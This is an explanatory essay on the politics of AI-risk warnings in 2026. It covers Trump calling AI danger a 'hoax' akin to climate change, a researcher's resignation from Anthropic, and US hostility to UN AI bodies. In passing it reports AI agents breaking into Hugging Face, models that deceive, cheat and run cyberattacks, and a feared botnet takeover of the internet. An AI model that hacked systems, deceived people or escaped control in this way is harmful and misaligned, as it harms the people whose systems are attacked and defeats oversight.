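Another version of the charge is that warnings about AI's dangers are a form of advertising. In 2023 Weiss-Blatt collected statements by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had said that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". She argued that such talk makes the product sound immensely powerful, which appeals to customers, investors and recruits. Her model was an argument from the internet debates by the journalist Joseph Bernstein. He had argued that alarm about disinformation on Facebook helped the company's sales, because advertisers would like a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

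The computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings about their own products "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines the Ford Motor Company announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and regretting that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. Newport argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop work immediately and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money.

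Amodei's position falls between the two. He thinks that others will build the technology anyway and that a careful company near the front can lead the rest to adopt safer practices. Someone who believes this can sincerely fear AI and still build it. The belief is also very convenient for the head of an AI company. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

The climate dispute has no close parallel to this. ExxonMobil's advertisements played down the danger, so climate sceptics could not say that oil companies were exaggerating the harm done by oil. When sceptics accused businesses of profiting from alarm, they meant firms such as Enron that expected to gain from the remedy. One of Newport's readers made the same comparison, commenting that fossil fuel companies had gone to great lengths to hide the danger.

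Advertising explains the companies' dramatic statements that commit them to nothing better than it explains Amodei's request that the government be able to block his company's training runs, although regulatory capture might explain that. Advertising also fits the timing less well. In 2016, Altman was already describing an attack by AI as a favourite doomsday scenario, though OpenAI had no chatbot to sell, and Amodei was doing research on AI risks, though Anthropic didn't yet exist.

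Sacks himself has described the warnings as bad for business. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reported in June on his reaction to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government a stake in AI companies. Sacks thought that Altman and Amodei had begun to retract their predictions of mass unemployment, but that "the damage to public trust is done". If he is right, the fear he had called a sophisticated strategy eight months earlier helped produce a proposal for part-nationalisation, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reason to want.

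## What happened when AI warnings were called the next climate hoax?

Sacks compared the AI debate with climate policy three months before Trump did. "AI has become the new climate change," he told the broadcaster Larry Kudlow in June 2026, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He meant that people were predicting an imminent catastrophe and demanding government intervention on very little evidence. But he said he was open to evidence, and he described Anthropic's model Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon".

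Trump's version in September had no such qualifications. It came at the end of a week in which the warnings reached far more people than ever before.

### From a resignation to a "hoax"

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

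The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he didn't accuse either of faking it. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

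*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts them at 169 million views by 13 September. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares their reach with that of earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

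Lichtenberg thought the difference was mainly due to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres since the spring. He also considered an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is not evidence for or against his claims.

The response from Coxon's former colleagues is better evidence, at least of what they believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), said Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, also supported Coxon's account, and a third, Joe Benton, called it "broadly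 accurate".

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

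He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He did not propose halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported the call for a slower pace.

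Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. On 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, he called those who wanted to slow AI down a "negative" force. The next day he posted about the subject six times on Truth Social, his social network.

*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, reports that Trump called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and said a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. That afternoon he wrote that people who say AI will destroy the world, and that data centres are bad for neighbourhoods, "are the same people that said, just a short time ago," that climate change would extinguish the world. Eastman (2026), in *Trump Calls AI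 Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax*, reprints the post and links to CNBC's report of it. In another post, Trump wrote that the AI hoax was "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or "the Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026).

Trump had already used much of this language about climate change. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that it was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world", as FactCheck.org recorded in *Trump Misleads on Climate Change and Renewables at U.N*. His wording was close to Inhofe's 2003 phrase, the "greatest hoax ever perpetrated on the American people". Trump therefore carried a charge from the climate dispute into the AI dispute. It is less clear whether he got the idea from Sacks, who had influence with him and had made the same comparison in June, or whether he simply calls most things he dislikes a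 hoax.

*"I Am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Sacks was milder in the CBS News interview published around the same time. He said developers were responsible for making their systems safe, which allows that safety may be a real concern.

Commentators used the comparison in opposite ways. Eastman, writing for the conservative site Legal Insurrection, treated it as established fact that climate change was a hoax and said reporters were using the same "scare tactics" about AI. Several climate-sceptic sites also used the comparison. Gearino (2026), in the Inside Climate News column *AI’s Meet-Cute With Climate Denial*, saw the posts as a sign that climate denial had found a new subject.

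Trump repeated the line about "the same people" on 21 September, as Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported. He had dinner plans with Amodei six days later but still opposed a slowdown, according to CNA's *Trump confirms meeting with Anthropic's Amodei, repeats dismissal of AI fears* (2026). Two days after that, the White House signed an accord with AI companies on voluntary safety commitments.

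The comparison with climate change combines three arguments: that earlier predictions of doom failed, that the people who made them are the same people now warning about AI, and that the fear is a pretext for control. Each could be true or false independently of the others.

### The failed predictions

Some well-known forecasts about AI were wrong. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who first described how intelligent machines might design ever better ones, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who later left Google to warn about AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not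 Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

Critics of AI warnings also often cite OpenAI's caution about its GPT-2 model. In February 2019 the company held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay was more a precaution than a prediction, but the danger was clearly smaller than many headlines suggested.

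Amodei thinks people exaggerated. In January 2026 he wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In his September essay, he says that the pause some campaigners proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Opponents of that pause can fairly claim that Amodei, now one of the most prominent advocates of slowing down, agrees with them about the 2023 proposal.

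But these are mostly errors about dates, jobs or particular products. The periods covered by many of the prominent forecasts of extinction have not yet ended. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, and Hubinger about the next ten years.

The more confident a forecast of catastrophe was, the more a safe period should count against it. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the chance of catastrophe in a decade is 10% or zero. If the decade passes safely, the listener should lower the probability that the 10% estimate was right from 50% to about 47%, because that estimate still gave a 90% chance of a safe decade. If the choice was between 90% and zero, the same safe decade should lower the probability of the 90% estimate from 50% to about 9%. Ten uneventful years would therefore count heavily against someone who had been nearly certain of disaster, but only slightly against Hubinger.

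Nobody would be left to look back on a forecast of human extinction that came true. Every forecast on record will therefore be a failure, whether the danger is large or small, and the fact that humanity survived the earlier ones is very weak evidence about the next.

A better test is whether the smaller events expected before a catastrophe have happened. Amodei says that the models of 2023 could not deceive people, cheat or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, and that current ones can. Safety researchers had long predicted such behaviour, and the attack on Hugging Face, a fairly dramatic example, makes their general picture more credible. It does not establish that the next step is an internet-wide botnet, still less human extinction, and a sceptic can accept the earlier predictions while waiting for evidence of the later ones.

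Forecasters have also underestimated AI. Lichtenberg notes that Hinton once thought human-level AI was decades away and shortened his estimate in 2023. Anyone who cites his prediction about radiologists as evidence that he overestimates AI should also count this revision. A poor forecasting record makes the future more uncertain, but it doesn't show that the future will be safe.

Critics often accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf. In Aesop's fable, a wolf does eventually come, and it eats the sheep because the villagers judge the danger by the boy's record instead of going to look. The boy's earlier alarms were also lies, whereas most mistaken forecasters believe what they say. False alarms are sometimes worth tolerating. Most people would keep a smoke alarm that went off twenty times for burnt toast and once for a fire, even if it annoyed them.

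That reply works only if responding to an alarm has little downside. Checking the kitchen takes a minute, but slowing AI could delay new medicines by years. Amodei, who wants to slow down, mentions in the same essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Each false alarm also makes people less likely to respond to the next. The critics have a good case for demanding stronger evidence before governments impose burdensome restrictions, but their case for ignoring that evidence when it arrives is much weaker.

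Sacks did cite current evidence in June, when he answered forecasts of an "imminent job apocalypse" with a report that American employers had added 172,000 jobs in May. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who said mass unemployment had already begun, but one month of hiring can't disprove a forecast about the next several years, just as one cold month can't disprove a climate forecast.

The climate half of Trump's comparison is weak as well. In May 2026 he posted that experts had "admitted" their climate projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Scientists had in fact made a regular revision to their scenarios. FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (2026) explains that the revision partly reflected the world's progress in moving away from fossil fuels. The Associated Press (2026) also noted that scientists use a range of scenarios because warming depends on how much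 carbon dioxide people emit. Each scenario describes what would happen if emissions followed a certain path, so the calculation may still have been right even if governments and companies choose another path.

Warnings about AI are usually conditional in the same way. Amodei fears growing damage from more powerful AI "without the necessary guardrails". This makes his forecast hard to refute. If companies slow down and nothing terrible happens, he can say the slowdown worked and Trump can say there was never any danger. Forecasters could reduce the problem by stating in advance what they expect under each policy, and by when.

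### The same people

Trump named nobody in his post about "the same people", but the claim is easy to check against a list of people who warn about AI. The best available list is the signatories of a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published in May 2023. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

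One of them was Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming and co-founded the climate campaign 350.org. Trump could point to others outside that list who have supported both causes. Bernie Sanders has campaigned for years on the climate and now wants to pause AI development. Musk left two of Trump's advisory councils in 2017 over the Paris Agreement and supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026.

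Most of the prominent signatories, however, are known for their work on AI. They include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, as well as Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. None of them became famous for predicting that global warming would end the world. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton, the researchers at the centre of the September dispute, work on training AI models or making them safe.

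Many AI researchers take climate change seriously, as most scientists do. Bengio and Hassabis co-wrote a 2019 paper on using machine learning to reduce emissions and adapt to warming. Another co-author was Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher who, unlike them, thinks fears of extinction from AI are overblown. No one could have inferred the three researchers' views on AI from their views on climate.

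Politicians' positions on AI risk don't always match their positions in the earlier disputes either. Within about two days of Coxon's posts, Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. Cruz, who is not a climate alarmist, had earlier warned that Agenda 21 would abolish golf courses and that the Obama administration was giving away the internet.

Oren Cass, a conservative policy writer, cited superintelligence as a reason to worry less about climate change, since superintelligence was also an enormous and uncertain threat but attracted far less attention. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, a prominent scholar of existential risk, estimated in 2020 that AI had about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Ord thinks climate change is a serious problem, but his estimate implies that he,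 like Trump, does not expect it to "extinguish" the world.

Trump's sentence also covered people who say data centres are bad for their neighbourhood. Environmental campaigners are certainly among them, because data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, but the opposition extends beyond the climate movement. Lichtenberg cites polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov in which at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity rates. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, moved over the summer to pause or restrict new ones.

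Even if the two groups had overlapped completely, that would matter only if their members had been badly wrong about the climate in a way likely to affect their judgement of AI. Climate scientists' temperature projections have done quite well, and the IPCC never forecast that warming would end the world. Some activists have talked that way, and anyone who did so about the climate and now does so about AI deserves extra scrutiny. Hubinger's claims concern the models that Anthropic builds, so a listener would learn more by asking how Anthropic tests those models than by asking about Hubinger's views on climate change.

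### The pretext

The most serious accusation is that the fear serves people who want power or money, though Trump and his allies disagreed about who those people were. Trump blamed Democrats for stoking the panic and said only China benefited from it. Basu reported that Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* suggested the backlash was a "psyop" connected with the election season and with the threat that freely available AI models pose to the big companies. According to Basu, Sacks also described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials.

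Some of these stories conflict. Sacks had argued that regulation would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller rivals, but Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

DuPont's history answers Trump's question. The company was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits on them. Two years later it announced that it would stop making them, and it didn't go bankrupt. Critics noted that it expected to sell the substitutes, but the scientists were still right about the ozone layer.

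Calling the warnings a pretext is a claim about the speakers' beliefs and motives. If it is true, they should be calmer in private than in public. Supran and Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's internal papers with its advertisements, and a similar comparison would be useful here. If Anthropic's internal messages showed executives laughing about extinction while they drafted speeches on it, Sacks would have a very strong case. Evidence that political campaigners had written drafts for Coxon, or that someone had paid him to resign at a chosen moment, would support the story of a psyop.

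Insiders have so far described an industry that plays down the danger instead. According to Coxon, many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the passage, in which he also denies that the warnings are "a marketing stunt". The headline of Amodei's CBS interview on 13 September was similar: "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. Such statements are weaker evidence than documents, and someone running a deception would say the same.

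Financial sacrifices are harder to fake than stated motives. Coxon told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still had a financial interest in AI because he owned shares in OpenAI. His posts might have raised the value of those shares if they made AI look powerful, or lowered it if they led to strict regulation. On balance, resigning seems to have cost him money, which counts against greed as his motive but doesn't show that he was right.

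The timing is suspicious only if one ignores the warnings made before September. In July, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter asking for ways to pace AI development. Hinton had given a similar warning in 2023, Leike in 2024 and Sharma in February 2026. An election may explain why some Democrats repeated Coxon's message so eagerly, but an operation planned for the midterms is unlikely to have needed Cruz.

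China is unlikely to be the hidden beneficiary. The Chinese government would certainly gain if only American companies slowed down, which is a good reason to include China in any agreement and to oppose a unilateral slowdown. But the day before Trump's posts, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangered his own country's security. Trump also claimed that Xi Jinping had recently declared that his government would not hold AI back, but Stan notes that Trump didn't say where Xi had made the statement.

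The strongest part of the accusation concerns money. In Fortune (2025), Nirit Weiss-Blatt described the network of groups concerned with existential risk as a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one. Wealthy donors have paid for much of the field's research and advocacy, and journalists should report on that as they do on the funding of climate sceptics. Another interviewee, Adelstein, replied that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it. He added that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than the fears the billionaires talk about. This suggests that if donors were trying to frighten the public about extinction, they had not succeeded much by then.

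Funding can explain why a message is widely heard. It can also bias research, because donors choose whom to support and researchers want to keep their jobs. The remedy is to have people with other sources of income check the work. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside the companies would help, provided the companies don't choose or pay them. Those evaluators would be well placed to find out whether the danger is exaggerated.

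### Covid and Y2K

Critics of the AI warnings cited the Covid-19 pandemic and Y2K as precedents, as well as climate change. Y2K was the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored the year as two digits and might read "00" as 1900.

Y2K can look like a false alarm because experts predicted chaos, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and very little went wrong. Programmers who worked on it reply that little went wrong because they had fixed the faults. The evidence is mixed, since some countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Probably the fault was real, some repairs were essential, and much of the money was wasted. That would be an argument for checking which AI precautions are worth their cost, and against calling either Y2K or AI risk a hoax.

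Covid is a poor example of a catastrophe warning that came to nothing, because more than a million Americans died. The people who bring it up generally have the response in mind. Officials advised the public against masks and then in favour of them, and schools in some places stayed shut for more than a year. Many voters concluded that experts will take control of ordinary life in an emergency and admit their mistakes late, if ever. Someone who drew that conclusion in 2020 could distrust Amodei in 2026 without ever having thought about Kyoto or the IPCC.

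Trump's use of the word "hoax" fits this wider distrust. At a rally in February 2020 he called the Democrats' criticism of his coronavirus response "their new hoax". Of the supposed hoaxes to which he compared the fear of AI in September 2026, only climate change was about a scientific forecast, so it was the natural choice for a post about people who predict the end of the world. The others concerned people who had investigated or opposed Trump, and in those posts he seems to have counted Amodei, whom he accused of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", among them.

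## How did the case against UN control pass from the internet to AI?

When Trump called the fear of AI a hoax in September 2026, he was disputing that AI is dangerous. Officials in his administration had already spent more than a year and a half making a separate argument, that foreign governments and international bodies should have no say in how Americans build AI. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could also accept that argument. Vice President JD Vance made part of it in Paris in February 2025. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, developed it at the UN Security Council in September 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026.

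### What the UN has set up

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the panel's annual summary report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

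The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its two co-chairs write a summary of the discussion. The co-chairs of the second meeting, in New York in 2027, must also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". Neither body deals with military AI. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both from existing resources. It also invited donations, which donors must make public.

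*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces both ideas to a UN advisory body's September 2024 report. That report proposed a panel comparable to the UN's existing ones on atomic radiation and climate change, so the IPCC was one of its precedents.

The United States let the August resolution pass without a vote, though it could easily have asked for one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American delegate demanded a vote that same morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

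The American position had hardened by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the panel's members. The US representative asked for a recorded vote, objected to the panel "with sovereignty in mind", and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had a senior role at a state-owned bank.

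America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday. In Dubai in 2012, 54 other countries had joined the United States in declining to sign the telecommunications treaty.

The new AI panel and the Dialogue have much less power than critics feared the ITU would gain in 2012. Delegates in Dubai were revising a treaty, which would bind the countries that joined it. Some delegates wanted states to be able to assign internet addresses and take them back, and others wanted content companies to pay network operators. The AI bodies have no treaty to revise and nothing like internet addresses to assign. They cannot license a model, inspect a laboratory or charge a fee, and governments can ignore the panel's report.

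Opponents can still argue that "common understandings" may be a first step towards something stronger, which some leaders do want. At the Security Council in September 2025, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", mainly for military AI, and Panama's foreign minister said the world urgently needed an international framework for developing and deploying AI. But governments would have to negotiate any treaty separately, and it would bind the United States only if the country joined. The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that it has a mandate to meet only once more.

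### Vance in Paris

Vance spoke on 11 February 2025 at a summit hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Its predecessor, held in Britain in 2023, had been about AI safety, but Vance said he had not come to discuss that. He said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a line The Spectator's *Read* uses to introduce its transcript. He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the…’*).

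Vance's main target was the European Union. According to The Japan Times (2025), he criticised its approach to both social media and AI, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media watchdog, quoted him as promising that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship".

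Vance also warned about authoritarian states, without naming China, and accused hostile powers of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said a country that worked with such regimes would be "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (*Vance warns against 'tightening the screws' on AI in rebuff of Europe*). The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint statement, which about 60 countries supported.

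Vance complained about European laws and Chinese technology, which had little to do with the UN. CSIS notes that American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance of AI. In 2019 the first Trump administration had endorsed AI principles drawn up by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in 2020 it helped found an international partnership on AI. Republican and Democratic administrations both worked with international bodies on AI for several years after the 2016 handover, so opposition to such bodies did not pass directly from the internet dispute to AI.

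### Kratsios at the Security Council

Kratsios spoke for less than five minutes on 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as saying that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance". The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the whole meeting, contains his arguments for this position.

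He described the benefits of AI but conceded that its misuse could weaken deterrence and strengthen "systems of political control". He argued that a good future would come from free citizens, prudent statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations", not from bureaucratic management. He said heavy regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also named three "ideological fixations" that he considered dangers to progress: social equity, "climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk".

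That was nine months before Sacks called AI "the new climate change". Each of the three items on Kratsios's list gives governments a reason to put conditions on AI. The list isn't just a set of forecasts he thought exaggerated, because social equity isn't a forecast. Climate policy affects AI directly because data centres need so much power. Earlier in the same meeting, Guterres had complained about the energy and water demands of large models, and in July 2026 he urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. So Kratsios may have been objecting to climate rules for AI as well as dismissing fears about climate and AI as alarmist.

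Like "alarmist" in the climate dispute, "fixation" describes the state of mind of the people who are worried. Yoshua Bengio had told the Council a little earlier that some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five or ten years, that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably follow instructions, and that governments should prepare for a loss of control even if it is unlikely. Kratsios thanked Bengio for the briefing but did not reply to any part of this argument.

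The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised Kratsios for telling the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI. The Council has more legal power than the General Assembly because it can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. But the United States could already veto any resolution that dictated its AI policy.

### Kratsios in New Delhi

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) was a longer speech and offered other countries more. Kratsios repeated that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He named the UN's Global Dialogue as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear", although it had held only its launch meeting, which the United States had not attended.

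The list of fixations changed a little. He said that "risk-focused obsessions" with subjects like the climate and equity give governments an excuse for centralised control by bureaucrats. He no longer named existential risk, but he criticised policies focused on "safety and speculative risks". Opponents of Agenda 21 had likewise argued that sustainable development was a pretext.

Kratsios supported some regulation. He said that people would trust AI only if laws protected their interests, and he backed a national framework covering children, censorship, intellectual property and workers. He preferred each country to make its own rules for particular uses and industries.

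### The arguments compared

Kratsios did not mention the Dubai conference or ICANN in either speech, so any link with the internet campaigns has to come from the arguments or the people who made them.

The charge that bureaucrats would take control changed least. Mary Bono Mack warned of a UN "power grab" in 2012, Cruz called ICANN's participants a "mini UN" in 2016, and Kratsios told his audience in New Delhi not to give up their ability to innovate "for the self-satisfaction of technocrats". The evidence for this charge has varied. In 2012 Russia submitted a text that would have given states equal rights to manage the internet. The 2016 plan for ICANN left governments in an advisory role. The AI panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in their first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

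The argument about censorship has changed more. McDowell and Cruz feared that Russia and China would gain influence over an international body and use it against free speech. Vance worried about what such governments could do with their own AI, which a UN vote would neither help nor prevent. His criticism of Europe is closer to Cruz's argument in 2016, when Cruz asked a Senate hearing to imagine an internet under European hate-speech laws.

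The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 does, according to CSIS, treat international governance efforts as increasingly subject to Chinese Communist Party influence. China wants a larger role for the UN. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council that the UN should be central to AI governance, and criticised "high fences around a small yard", which CSIS takes as a reference to American export controls. Russia's representative doubted that AI in general fell within the Security Council's mandate, and complained that Western states had too many seats on the Council. But five months later Russia voted for the panel in the General Assembly, where Western states are a small minority.

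The internet campaigners had the more specific argument about innovation. The telephone companies' plan would have charged for sending data, and the Center for Democracy & Technology could explain why websites might then stop serving poor countries. The UN panel's annual report imposes no costs on anyone. The innovation argument is stronger against the European laws Vance had in mind, which do impose costs. The EU itself has since postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

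Kratsios gave the example of nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned for decades out of fear. The example does little to support a case against international bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United States helped create in 1957, inspects nuclear sites in many countries, but construction costs, domestic regulation and local opposition were the main reasons American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades.

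One phrase in the innovation argument, "permissionless innovation", can be traced to internet policy, where people had long used it for the freedom to launch a website or service without asking a network operator or a regulator. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance's vision as "permissionless innovation-oriented". The shared phrase is better evidence that the argument passed from the internet to AI than another complaint about bureaucrats would be, but R Street was describing Vance's vision in its own words, so the phrase doesn't show where Vance got his ideas.

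Sovereignty, the last of the four arguments, was also the one that American officials changed most.

### From multistakeholder governance to "sovereign AI"

In 2012 American officials opposed UN control of the internet and defended an existing alternative, multistakeholder governance. The Obama administration justified the 2016 handover on the same grounds, and even critics such as Rosenzweig accepted that model in principle.

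Kratsios did not mention multistakeholder governance in either speech. His alternative was for each country to make its own rules and run AI on American technology. In New Delhi he urged countries to acquire "sovereign infrastructure, sovereign data, sovereign models, and sovereign policies within your borders". He thought it unrealistic for any country to build everything alone, and wanted them to buy the best available parts, preferably American ones, while their own companies caught up. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American firms. He announced new AI programmes at several US agencies that finance exports and development, and a volunteer corps to help developing countries use the technology. He also mentioned a new World Bank fund, so he did not object to an international body paying for AI.

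The United States now uses some of the language of sovereignty that it once opposed. In 2012 Russia wanted the Dubai treaty to recognise a sovereign right over the internet, and the United States fought to keep such language out. Kratsios now encourages governments to keep sensitive data and AI systems within their borders. Russia wanted more control over information, while Kratsios wants to win customers from China, but a government could also use a sovereign model and sovereign data for censorship.

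The UN has adopted some of the language Americans used against it. The General Assembly promised "open, transparent and inclusive discussions" with all stakeholders, and the ITU, whose 2012 treaty conference caused the alarm, describes the Dialogue in similar terms. Participants from outside government can speak there, but only governments negotiate the common understandings.

Some large American companies have been friendlier to the UN than their government has. Microsoft and Meta took part in the Dialogue's launch, although Meta also recommended the administration's action plan as a model. Google, which campaigned against the Dubai proposals, now has an executive on an AI commission that the ITU launched in July 2026, as do Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic.

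One reason for the change is that AI has no equivalent of ICANN and the internet's engineering bodies, which had been working for years when Congress praised them in 2012. A few companies decide how the most advanced AI models behave, and the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's report. An American official who wants to preserve the existing arrangement has to defend companies and national governments, because they are in charge.

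A country that accepts the offer and runs its hospitals and ministries on American models depends on Washington to keep them available. Tanner and colleagues describe a July 2026 meeting of policy experts who said that many partners in an American-led technology alliance were seeking reassurance about their access after the US government held back Anthropic's Fable 5 model. America's special role in ICANN had given other governments an excuse to demand special roles of their own, and dependence on American AI could give them a better excuse.

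### The version on television

On 16 September 2026, two days after Trump's "hoax" posts, Laura Ingraham interviewed Sacks on Fox News. *My interview with @IngrahamAngle last night* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the conservative forum Free Republic, lists the on-screen captions, which included "BEWARE OF THE GLOBAL ELITES", "DEMOCRACY DESTROYERS STRIKE AGAIN" and "BERNIE BEGS TRUMP FOR AN AI TREATY WITH CHINA". The captions were the broadcaster's and do not show that Sacks used those words. According to the forum user, Sacks had argued that week against a global pact, which China was unlikely to join.

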